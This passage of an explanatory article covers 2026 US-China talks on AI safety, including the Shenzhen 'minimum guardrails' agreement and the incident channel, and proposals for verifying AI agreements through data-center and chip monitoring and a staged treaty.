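The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit. This is a good argument against counting AI models like missiles. It is weaker against limits on chips and data centers, which are physical and countable, though counting them reveals little about talent or algorithms.

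### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks between the United States and China are far from producing a verification clause. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese statement referred to continuing the dialogue and keeping AI under human control.

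In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan points out that these measures include no verification and do not limit either country's AI development. She classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. As late as November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

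Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Satellites could not check that promise, because military movements could look the same whether or not a human was involved in the decision.

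The Shenzhen meeting also showed how far apart the two governments remain. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. Such restrictions give Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers, which makes it harder to count chips from sales records.

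Researchers have gone further than officials. On November 24, a group that included Chinese and Western specialists published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn AI safety goals into claims that each country could check. It discusses three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper is not a government proposal, and it states that the methods vary in maturity and need testing. Its main diplomatic value may be that Chinese and Western experts have written down a common set of options before any formal negotiation on verification.

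MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty begins similarly. In the first stage, leaders would make joint declarations and fund research on verification. In the second, they would open secure channels and exchange confidential information each year, including the locations and capacities of data centers. Binding limits would come only in the third stage. The incident channel fits the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of data-center locations.

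The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies start preparing before there is an agreement, by using satellite and infrared images, intercepted signals, human sources and chip-supply records to learn where foreign competitors keep their compute and how they use it. It argues that verifying declared data centers is of little use if a country may have large undeclared ones, and that governments may want a deal before better verification technology is ready. It says barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

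This recommendation is more practical for locating compute than for learning how a rival uses it. Following it would also let the United States establish a baseline of existing sites before an agreement gave anyone a reason to hide them. China could do the same, and neither country would need the other's permission.

The institute also wants the United States to discuss in the bilateral dialogue which verification technologies the two countries would use and whether they or a third party would do the checking. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced such a discussion or any other official step toward verification since the Shenzhen meeting.
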